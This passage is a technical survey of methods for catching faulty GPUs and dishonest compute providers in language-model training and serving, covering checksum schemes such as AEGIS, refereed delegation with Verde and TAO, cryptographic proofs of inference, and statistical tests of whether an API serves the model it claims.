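Some faulty nodes calculate correctly but slowly. If 999 nodes need 10 seconds for a step and one needs 12, all 1,000 take 12 seconds because they wait for the last gradient. Neither the results nor the total step times show which node is responsible, so Salpekar and colleagues measure how long each GPU spends in the joint exchange of data. The slow GPU spends the least time there because it arrives last and doesn't wait for the others. Their tool also handles jobs that stop completely. When the researchers deliberately caused about 1,500 such stalls, it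 identified the right server in 97.8 percent of them.

ByteRobust locates stalls by comparing where in the program each machine stopped. Most healthy machines stop at the same point, so the system looks for the exceptions and removes the parallel group they share. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of stress tests then showed that two had defective cores.

*Guard* (2026) combines monitoring during training with tests outside it. The tests run small workloads on a few nodes at a time, and the nodes communicate much as they do in real training, which can expose a degraded network link. *Guard* reports that it improved use of the processors' computing capacity by up to 1.7 times and reduced the variation in step times between runs from 20 percent to 1 percent.

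## From 2025: checking an accelerator's arithmetic while training runs

To catch faults that cause neither a crash nor an unusual loss, GPUs have to check their results during training, with little enough overhead that the checks can stay on for months. Most attempts start from a method Huang and Abraham published in 1984 for checking matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a language model.

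### Row sums and column sums

Suppose a GPU multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check relies on the identity

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by this column adds up each of its rows. On the left, the rows of the finished product add up to 41 and 93. On the right, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU returns 45 instead of 43, the second row adds up to 95, which reveals the error.

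A similar check on the columns shows which entry is wrong:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 45 | 50 | 95 | 93 |
| Sum | 64 | 72 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 1 fail, so the wrong entry is where they cross. Both sums are too high by 2, so subtracting 2 corrects it.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a way to find the faulty column from the rows alone. The method uses a second sum, in which the first entry counts once, the second twice, and so on. For row 2, this sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but the faulty row gives 145, a difference of 2. Dividing that by the difference in the plain sum, also 2, gives 1, the number of the faulty column. If a row has two or more errors, the division can give the wrong column.

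For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the row check takes about 50 million operations, less than 0.1 percent of the 69 billion multiplications in the product. Real overheads are higher, and Gao and colleagues measured an average of 12 percent on Ascend accelerators.

### Why rounding hides faults

Floating-point rounding makes the two sides of the identity differ even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms but low enough to catch real errors.

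The classical threshold is the number of products in each sum multiplied by the format's relative rounding error. Khosla (2026) explains in *Calibrating the Checksum* that the theory behind this threshold holds only if its value is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the threshold is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in BF16.

Ma and colleagues tried the check on their fifteen defective nodes, using 32-bit arithmetic because the check had raised false alarms on healthy nodes in BF16. It flagged errors frequently on only one node. They suggest that many errors were too small to distinguish from rounding, or occurred outside matrix multiplication. Running the check may also have made errors rarer, as their detailed comparisons seem to have done.

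Khosla instead set a threshold for BF16 by measuring 20,000 multiplications on a healthy GPU, aiming for one false alarm in a million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in the results of finished multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, or 76 percent, short of Khosla's preset goal of 90 percent. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest bits, which change a number by about 3 percent at most.

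Missing such small errors may do little harm to the model, since only exponent flips measurably worsened it in Altenbernd and colleagues' first experiment. Missing them matters more when the aim is to find defective chips, because a chip that makes small errors may later make large ones.

### AEGIS: a quick check, then a definitive one

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which ByteDance has used in production training. A sensor on each GPU makes a quick check right after a calculation and saves a small amount of evidence if the result looks suspicious. A verifier later determines whether the result was wrong, and AEGIS reports the GPU only if it was.

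The sensor avoids much of the rounding problem by computing its checksums before the results are rounded to BF16. The matrix units in modern GPUs multiply BF16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit accumulators, and they round to BF16 only when they write out the result. AEGIS adds up each row while the numbers are still in the accumulators.

Suppose a row has 4,096 entries, positive and negative, with sizes between 256 and 512. BF16 can represent only every second whole number in this range, so rounding changes each entry by up to 1. These rounding errors typically add up to about 37 across the row, enough to hide an entry that is wrong by 20. In the accumulators, the gap between neighbouring numbers is only about 0.00003, so an error of 20 is obvious.

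Lei and colleagues compared the two kinds of checksum by inserting errors. The accumulator checksums caught nearly all errors as large as their own typical rounding difference. Checksums of the rounded results did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger, and they never located a fault in production.

When the difference in a forward multiplication exceeds the threshold, the GPU saves the row of A with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of the product. Later it repeats that part of the multiplication and compares the results bit for bit. Rounding can't cause a false report at this stage, because the software is deterministic. To limit the number of repeats, AEGIS raises the threshold after a suspicious result, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a period without suspicious results.

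A GPU that makes the same mistake both times would pass this test. Lei and colleagues saw only intermittent faults. When one faulty GPU trained the same small model 50 times, the loss went wrong in only one run. But Zheng and colleagues' study of ByteDance's defective GPUs found error rates of up to 100 percent, so some chips may err too consistently for AEGIS to confirm.

### A check for attention

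AEGIS checks attention, the operation with which a model relates tokens to each other, by a different identity. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors called values for each token. The weights form a matrix P, and each row of P adds up to 1. In the backward pass, the GPU starts from dO, the gradient for attention's outputs, and computes dV, the gradient for the values:

dV = PᵀdO

Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped, so each column of Pᵀ adds up to 1. If 1ᵀ is a row of ones, this means that 1ᵀPᵀ = 1ᵀ, and therefore

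1ᵀdV = (1ᵀPᵀ)dO = 1ᵀdO

Each column of dV must have the same sum as the matching column of dO. Suppose P has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), and dO is (10, 20). Then dV is (0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 20), or (11, 19), and both gradients add up to 30. If a fault changes the 0.3 to 0.5, dV becomes (11, 21), which adds up to 32.

This comparison checks several operations at once. The GPU calculates P from results of both the forward and backward passes, and an error in any of them generally stops the rows of P from adding up to 1.

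### Fingerprints of repeated work

AEGIS also checks for errors using computations that training already repeats. To save memory, large training runs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. The two versions should match exactly, so AEGIS can compare them without a threshold.

AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether an odd number of the original numbers have a 1 in that position. For 0101, 0011 and 1000, the fingerprint is 1110. Flipping any one bit changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. AEGIS fingerprints only the last result in each repeated sequence, because an earlier error would change that result too. This method also covers operations with no available checksum identity. If another GPU has sent a wrong input, both versions start from it and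 still match, so AEGIS doesn't flag the GPU that received it.

The verifier runs mostly when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In a pipeline, a GPU often waits for data from the stage before or after it, and AEGIS runs the queued repeats in these gaps. It reserves a short period at the end of each training step for any that remain.

Because AEGIS repeats only the most suspicious calculations, it also compares the copies of the model with each other. For each operation, it finds the checksum difference that 90 percent of the copies stay below. It issues a warning if one copy exceeds that threshold by a large factor, such as a million. A warning means the copy is suspicious but doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it.

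### What AEGIS found and what it could not count

In 35 million GPU-hours of training, AEGIS identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Engineers who waited for a visible failure, such as a NaN, would have noticed only three of the 18. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. AEGIS slowed jobs on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 percent.

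Fingerprints caught 12 of the incidents, while checksums and the related warnings caught six. The comparison is biased against checksums because AEGIS computed them for only a sample of operations to save time. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, checking every multiplication raised the average overhead to about 2.4 percent.

The errors could sometimes be traced to a particular part of a chip. When one GPU produced wrong numbers in regular groups of four, Lei and colleagues found the fault in one of its execution units, whose matrix circuits failed on inputs that the unit's other circuits handled correctly. In another case, a single bit had flipped in memory without triggering the memory's own error correction.

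Lei and colleagues also ran a training job ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. AEGIS detected all eight, although no single one of its methods did. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests took hours and found two. The comparison is biased towards AEGIS, because all eight machines had passed offline stress tests before they entered service.

Nobody knows how many faults AEGIS missed. Lei and colleagues found one other defective GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check. They also periodically replayed deterministic training jobs and got matching losses, but such a test could easily miss a fault that shows up in one run out of 50.

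It is also unclear how many of the 21 warnings reflected real faults. Eleven came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce. Six came from one GPU over a month, but no offline test could confirm that it was defective. Another three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and were probably false alarms.

### Running every operation twice

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of every operation, including the non-linear ones that checksums can't easily cover. Like AEGIS, it uses the results that training recomputes anyway, and it schedules most of the remaining repeats for times when the GPU is waiting for data. On up to 32 GPUs, training was 3 to 14 percent slower than without checks, but 12 to 35 percent faster than when each GPU repeated every operation immediately.

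Park and colleagues call this complete detection, but it misses an error if the GPU makes the same mistake twice. According to Papernotes' *SpareTrain*, a third-party summary, the system discards and recomputes the whole training step after a mismatch on any GPU. SpareTrain is therefore designed to repair the step. Because each GPU compares its own results, an operator could record which one had the mismatch, but the experiments measured speed, not how well the system finds defective hardware.

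There is much stronger evidence that AEGIS finds defective chips, and it adds less overhead than SpareTrain. SpareTrain makes more sense for a developer who wants every operation checked and can accept the delay.

### Repairing the harmful errors

TrainSDC, by Xia and colleagues, focuses on the errors that did lasting harm in their experiments. It computes the queries and keys in attention twice and compares fingerprints. An extra fingerprint depends on each number's position, which makes two errors less likely to cancel out.

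For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC measures how much selected layers enlarge the numbers that pass through them, and compares each worker with the median of the others. For example, if five workers show an increase of about 2 percent and the sixth shows 30 percent, the sixth is the suspect. This check identifies a device, but it often misses small faults. On the two models tested, it caught 85 and 67 percent of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, but only 35 and 15 percent of those that corrupted ten. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps.

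In the backward pass, TrainSDC makes errors less harmful without detecting them. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing the gradients and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. The scaling changes which exponent bits are 0. For a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, flipping one particular exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 65,536. After scaling, the same bit is 1, so flipping it divides the value by 65,536 and does much less damage.

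TrainSDC's overhead was 1.65 percent on one model and 6.76 percent on the other. After an alarm, TrainSDC discards the step's gradients and recomputes them. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues switched off the faults during recomputation. That is realistic for a passing disturbance such as a cosmic ray, but Lei and colleagues traced all the incidents in their study to permanent defects, which could corrupt the recomputed gradients too.

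Altenbernd and colleagues check only the size of the parameter updates. At each step, they take the group of parameters with the largest typical update and measure how much its size has changed since the previous step. They raise an alarm if

change > usual change / (α × √G)

where α sets the sensitivity and G is the increase in the overall size of the gradient. With their setting of α = 0.05, an increase of 4 triggers an alarm if the change is more than 10 times the usual one, while an increase of 100 lowers this to twice the usual one. The GPU then repeats the step. If it gets the same result again, the alarm was probably false.

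This added about 1 percent to the running time. In tests with the smallest model, injected faults raised the loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. Altenbernd and colleagues also did not inject faults into the repeated steps. All their tests used a single GPU, so they did not show whether the method could identify a faulty device among several. They suggest that each worker in a cluster could run the check before the gradients are averaged, which would identify the faulty worker. If the cluster runs it after averaging, all workers make the same decision, but the check can't identify the source of the fault.

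### Exact locations in whole-number arithmetic

Some developers serve models in 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. Sums of whole numbers need no rounding, so any mismatch is an error. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) uses this property in SProbe, a checker for inference.

Plain row and column sums can miss errors even without rounding. If the rows of the earlier product change from (19, 22) and (43, 50) to (20, 21) and (42, 51), all four entries are wrong but every row and column sum stays the same. SProbe therefore multiplies the columns by successive powers of a random number r. With weights of 1 and r, the errors in the first row add up to 1 − r, which is zero only if r is 1. SProbe draws three such numbers from a very large range only after the GPU has finished the multiplication. For rows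 of 16,384 numbers, the chance of missing an error is below one in 2¹⁴¹.

If the check fails, SProbe calculates eight weighted sums per row and solves for the positions and exact sizes of up to four errors. In the main software tests, it detected all 560 error patterns and correctly repaired every pattern with no more than four errors in any one row. For the other patterns, it recomputed the whole product.

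SProbe records the GPU, layer, row and column of each error, so it can repair the result and identify the device. In every configuration tested, recomputing the product was faster than locating the errors, so the location is useful mainly for diagnosing the chip. The initial check took 49 percent as long as the multiplication for 16,384 by 16,384 matrices, and 11 percent for 65,536 by 65,536. In a medical language model, it reduced the speed of text generation by 30 percent. SProbe doesn't work for ordinary floating-point training, because rounding would make nearly every entry in a row look slightly wrong.

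### Why a dishonest operator can pass

These checks mostly run on the hardware they are meant to check. This works for accidents, because a fault that corrupts a result is very unlikely to change the checksum by exactly the amount needed to hide it. But a dishonest operator can falsify both the result and the check. They can return a false product and report a checksum difference of zero, or submit the same false result twice so that the fingerprints match. Comparing copies of the model doesn't help either, because the operator can report a checksum difference close to everyone else's.

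Even if someone else does the sums, an operator who knows the check in advance can design a false result to pass it. For example, they could avoid calculating the attention weights by giving every token equal weight. In the earlier example, all four entries of P would be 0.5, and dV would be (15, 15) instead of (11, 19). The entries of dV would still add up to 30, so the false result would pass the attention check.

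Random weights like SProbe's would prevent this if an outsider drew them after the operator committed to a result, then did the sums independently. But the outsider would need the matrices, and in SProbe's format a single 16,384 by 16,384 product takes up about a gigabyte. One training step of a large model involves hundreds of multiplications. The outsider would also have to establish that the operator multiplied the right matrices, because a correct product of the wrong data passes all of these checks.

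## From 2025: settling a dispute by finding the first step where two runs differ

An outsider can check a dishonest operator's work with little computation if somebody else has done the same work. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed the method researchers now call refereed delegation in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). A client gives the same program to several providers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client, works out who is wrong. The client gets the correct answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

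A majority vote can't guarantee this, because colluders can outvote an honest provider. The referee instead finds the step where the computations diverge and repeats only that step, so s + 1 providers are enough to expose s bad ones. The elimination tournaments for gradients have the same advantage, but they require the main node to have enough hardware to run the model.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype for ordinary Windows programs on cloud servers. AI training is harder to referee, because the state of a large model fills many gigabytes and different GPUs round numbers differently. *Verde* (2025), by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn, adapts the method to deal with both problems.

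### Finding the step

Suppose providers A and B each train the same model for 1,024 steps, with the same starting parameters, data and random seeds. After every step, each provider hashes its complete state, meaning the parameters and the running averages that the training method keeps. The hashes commit each provider to its results without requiring it to send the full state.

The final hashes differ, so the referee asks both for the hash after step 512. These match, so the runs first differ somewhere in the second half. The hashes after step 768 differ, so the referee continues with steps 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. The ten answers show that A and B agreed after step 699 and disagreed after step 700. Each question halves the range, so ten are always enough for 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, and a million steps would take 20.

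A dishonest provider can't defeat the search by inventing hashes. The remaining range always begins with a state both providers accept and ends with one they dispute, so it must narrow to a single step that at least one of them got wrong.

But hashing every step is slow. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the state of a model with 8 billion parameters, so hashing 1,024 steps would take more than four hours. Verde therefore saves only some of the states and sends their hashes in batches instead of repeatedly halving the range of steps. With 32 saved states, A and B would agree after step 672 and disagree after step 704. They would then rerun the 32 steps in between, hash each one and find the difference at step 700. Each provider would run step 700 once more for the next phase, repeating 33 steps in total, or about 3 percent of the work.

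Saving more states reduces the repeated work but takes more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that saving 20 states per round keeps the repeated work under 6 percent and takes a few hundred gigabytes for the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model. Saving 100 would cut the repeated work to about 1 percent but take a few terabytes.

### Finding the operation

A single training step is still too much for a small referee, so Verde breaks it down into a list of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The list covers the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, in an order that everyone knows in advance. For each operation, the providers record what it does, which operations supply its inputs, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. They send the referee a hash of each record, and the referee looks for the first hash that differs between providers.

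The providers can't change these records between the two phases without being detected, because the hash that each gave for the state after step 700 is the root of a Merkle tree built from them. A Merkle tree hashes items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record would change the root.

Suppose the records first differ at an operation that multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6). A reports the correct output, (17, 39), and B reports (17, 40). The providers send the referee the matrix and the vector. The referee repeats the multiplication and finds that B is wrong.

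B could try a subtler lie. It could report an input of (5, 6.25) and an output of (17.5, 40), which is correct arithmetic on a false input. The referee must therefore also establish where the input came from:

- If it came from an earlier operation, A and B have already agreed on that operation's record, which contains the hash of its output. Only A's input matches.
- If it is a parameter, it must belong to the state after step 699, which both accepted. The honest provider can prove this with a few hashes from the Merkle tree, and B can't.
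- If it is training data, the referee can compare it with the data the client supplied.

B might also have carried out a different operation, for example by leaving out a layer. The referee detects this by comparing the record with the client's description of the model. It has to do arithmetic only when the providers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output. Even then, it can split a large matrix multiplication into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

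With more than two providers, the referee groups those that gave the same answer and settles the disputes between groups one pair at a time. An honest provider is guaranteed to win only if honest machines produce exactly the same bits, because the referee would treat a rounding difference as a lie.

### Making different GPUs agree

Gensyn's software library RepOps makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, since they don't affect each other, but adds the products within each entry one at a time in a fixed order. It also replaces functions such as the exponential and the sine, whose results can vary between devices.

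The fixed order leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity unused. Arun and colleagues measured the extra running time compared with ordinary software:

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
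| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The paper's introduction lists the overhead for large matrix multiplications as less than 30 percent, but its benchmarks show about 35 percent on one GPU and 60 to 70 percent on another. The client also pays two providers, so training the 1-billion-parameter model on the A100 costs about 3.3 times as much as an ordinary run.

The overhead is probably higher for large models. These tests used 32-bit numbers because GPUs follow the common rounding standard less consistently in 16-bit formats, but developers usually train in 16 bits to save time and memory. RepOps also covered only models that run on a single GPU. Every large training run needs to exchange data among many GPUs, which Arun and colleagues left to future work.

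### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets every provider use its usual software and accepts answers that differ slightly. One provider runs the model and posts a commitment to its answer. Anyone who reruns the model and gets a clearly different answer can challenge it within a set period. The provider and challenger then split the model's operations into parts, find the first part whose outputs differ by too much, and repeat this until one operation remains. In tests on four models, splitting the operations in half each time took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.4 and 1.2 times as much computation as one run of the model.

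TAO uses two kinds of limit on the difference. One is a worst-case rounding bound, like the classical threshold for checksums. For a sum of k + 1 numbers, it is about

k × u × (the sum of the numbers' sizes)

where u is the largest relative error in a single rounding, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. For 4,096 numbers of size 1, this allows an error of 1.0. Rounding errors partly cancel, so Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic limit that replaces k with 4√k and holds at least 99.93 percent of the time. It allows about 0.06.

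The other limit is empirical. It comes from running each model on four types of GPU with 50 different inputs, recording the largest differences for every operation, and multiplying them by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

Yao and colleagues tested what an attacker could hide by altering the results of many operations at once, always within the limits, to make the model choose a different token or label. With the empirical limits, no attack succeeded on any of the three models, and 1,000 honest runs per model caused no false alarms. With the probabilistic limit, up to 2.4 percent of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. With the worst-case limit, up to 12.6 percent succeeded on the same model and 58.6 percent on BERT-large, an older text model.

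The zero success rate is less reassuring than it looks because the attacks on Qwen3-8B aimed at randomly chosen tokens, to most of which the model assigned very low probabilities. On average, the failed attacks narrowed the gap between the scores of the target and the model's top choice by about 0.8, or by about 2 when the limits were three times as loose. A shift of 0.8 is enough to change the output if the runner-up is at least 45 percent as likely as the top choice, as with "know" and "have" earlier. An attacker could therefore probably steer an answer wherever two words are nearly tied. Honest hardware differences can also change the output in these cases, so a check that tolerates them can't easily rule out such an attack.

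Checking against the tighter empirical limits also requires more trust. If the disputed output passes the theoretical check, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output is within the empirical limits. This brings back the assumption of an honest majority, though only for a single operation.

### If nobody disputes the result

If all providers return the same false answer, the referee has no dispute to settle. If all of them are dishonest but give different answers, Verde exposes every provider except one and accepts that one's false result. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as providers renting machines in the same data centre might.

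Verifiers may not bother to check answers, which is a more ordinary danger than conspiracy. *VeriLLM* (2025) calls this the "Verifier's Dilemma". Checking an answer takes as much work as producing it and earns nothing if the answer is right. If most providers are honest, verifiers have little reason to check, and cheating becomes safe. In TAO, an unchallenged answer becomes final when the challenge period ends, so Yao and colleagues add random audits and deposits.

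People have more incentive to check an answer when they could lose money if it is wrong. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* describes a platform where people trade on the outcome of events and an AI model with fixed parameters decides what the outcome was. Gensyn's reproducible software lets anyone rerun the decision on different hardware and get the same output, and a trader who lost money because of a wrong decision would have good reason to rerun it.

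Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* dates Delphi's full launch to 22 April 2026 and lists auditable training as a goal for the third quarter. Gensyn also offers Judge, which evaluates AI models and, according to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, uses Verde to find the operation where providers' results differ. These products apply the method to running finished models, where settling disputes is much easier than in a large training run.

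### Proofs that need no second provider

A cryptographic proof lets a single provider show that it computed an answer correctly. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, then turns the whole computation into equations between whole numbers and proves that they all hold. The verifier tests the equations at random points instead of repeating the work. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so they will almost certainly differ at a random point. The same principle works for much larger equations.

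Arun and colleagues dismissed this approach in early 2025 because producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as running the model. That is no longer true for inference. In *Sable* (November 2026), Solberg proved answers from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute them. Anthropic released FlashProve the same month, having tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times ordinary serving, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

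| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Keeps the parameters secret | No | Yes |

The overheads are closer than they look because Solberg compared Sable with a server built for the same whole-number model. Against faster standard software, Sable's overhead factor is about 90. At rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Progress has been very fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the model that FlashProve uses.

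Having two providers run the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps would cost about four times as much as one ordinary run, so refereed delegation is still at least ten times cheaper than a proof. But it would be the better choice only where the client can find a second provider that is independent of the first. A proof doesn't require a second provider, and at a few cents per answer, a client can afford proofs for occasional audits.

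Both proof systems require the provider to serve a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which changes its answers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original model 86.3 percent of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the first choices of FlashProve's model at every token. A client who treated such a mismatch as fraud would accuse an honest provider. A proof can also fail because an intermediary altered the reply on its way to the client, so a failure doesn't always show who is at fault.

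Checking only part of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all intermediate values and then reveal those along one path through the network. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the entire computation, took 388 seconds. However, checking one path can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

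Proofs of training still take much more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a single 512-token test on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the parameters took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model. Training changes the parameters at every step, and at that rate, committing again after each of the 1,024 steps in the earlier example would take about three weeks. In Verde, each provider would have to repeat 33 steps, and only if there was a dispute.

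## From 2025: checking the servers that answer users' requests

Cryptographic proofs and refereed disputes both multiply the computation needed for each answer. A checker can use less computation by testing a sample of answers and combining the evidence, because a badly configured server usually makes the same kind of error in many answers.

### What can go wrong at a server

A company that sells access to a 70-billion-parameter model can save money by secretly answering with an 8-billion-parameter one. It can also compress the larger model through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Seventy billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Some servers also compress the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. Compression changes the answers, though mild compression may change few.

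*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) adds that a provider could put hidden instructions in front of the user's, for example to advertise a product. An operator could also edit an answer after the model has written it.

Many servers that give bad answers do so by accident. The operator may have chosen the wrong settings or prompt format, or the software or a chip may be faulty. A user who sees only the answers often can't tell an accident from fraud.

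### Why two honest servers give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, two honest servers will disagree 48 percent of the time. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and at zero the server always picks the most likely token.

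Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the answers identical, because rounding differences can still change which token is most likely. According to *DiFR*, Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. A checker that compared answers word for word would flag many honest servers.

### Comparing many answers

A user who sees only text can still test whether a server's answers follow the same statistical pattern as those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from both. For every pair of answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which the tokens match. The distance between the two sets is then

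distance = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the server's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

Suppose the reference model answers "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the server answers "an old fox" and "an old dog". The two reference answers match in two word positions, and so do the two server answers. A reference answer and a server answer match in 0.5 positions on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be zero on average.

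Gao, Liang and Guestrin drew both sets from the reference model 1,000 times to find out how large a distance chance can produce. They set the threshold so that an honest server would fail 5 percent of the time. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It almost always detected a completely different model, but distinguished the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 percent of the time.

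In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 percent, chance would explain less than one failure, but 11 services failed. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than a dollar. A failure shows that the answers differ, not why they do. Together, one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect the answers, passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

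The test doesn't need the model's parameters, so it also works for closed models if the developer's own service provides the reference answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer access to official models. At one, the answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the questions asked. A dishonest provider might also notice someone asking the same question ten times and use the right model for those requests.

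### Finding the node that stands apart

A network may instead compare its nodes with each other. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025) tried this for Gaia, a network in which people serve language models from their own computers. A separate model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Answers from nodes that run the required model should form a cluster, and a node whose answers fall far outside it is probably running something else.

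In the paper's test, three known models each answered 20 factual questions 25 times. The average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter among one model's own answers. That ratio is misleading because, by the paper's formulas, the distance combines the differences across all 1,536 numbers representing an answer, while the scatter is an average per number. On the same scale, the scatter is about 39 times larger (the square root of 1,536), so the distance is only 0.8 to 1.7 times the scatter. Averages over 25 answers can still distinguish these models, but the evidence that one answer is enough is much weaker than the original ratio suggests.

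The study doesn't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. It also didn't test compressed versions of the right model, which should be harder to recognise than a different model. Like a majority vote, the method relies on most nodes being honest.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of a model's internal results

A provider that cooperates can supply much better evidence than text. As the model writes an answer, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, which the server uses to calculate the next token's probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A checker can run the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compare the resulting lists with the provider's. This takes less time than writing the answer because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together.

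Sending every list would take 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens, so Ong and colleagues reduce this to a fingerprint of 258 bytes. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest numbers in the list, which rounding affects least. To save space, it stores a formula that gives each number's value from its position, instead of storing the positions and values separately. For example, the values 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5 both lie on the line y = 2x + 1, so the server could store just 2 and 1. For 128 values, it stores the 128 coefficients of a curve, plus one number needed for decoding.

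The checker reads the values off the curve and compares them with its own. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have different exponents, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

Ong and colleagues tested three models on different GPUs, with different numbers of GPUs and different attention software. Honest servers had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Servers that added a hidden instruction to the prompt had at least 67, even when it was only a short instruction to praise tacos. Servers that used the wrong model had at least 125. In these experiments, TOPLOC therefore caught every dishonest server and flagged no honest ones. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the errors in the same experiments, so TOPLOC's error rates on new hardware could be higher.

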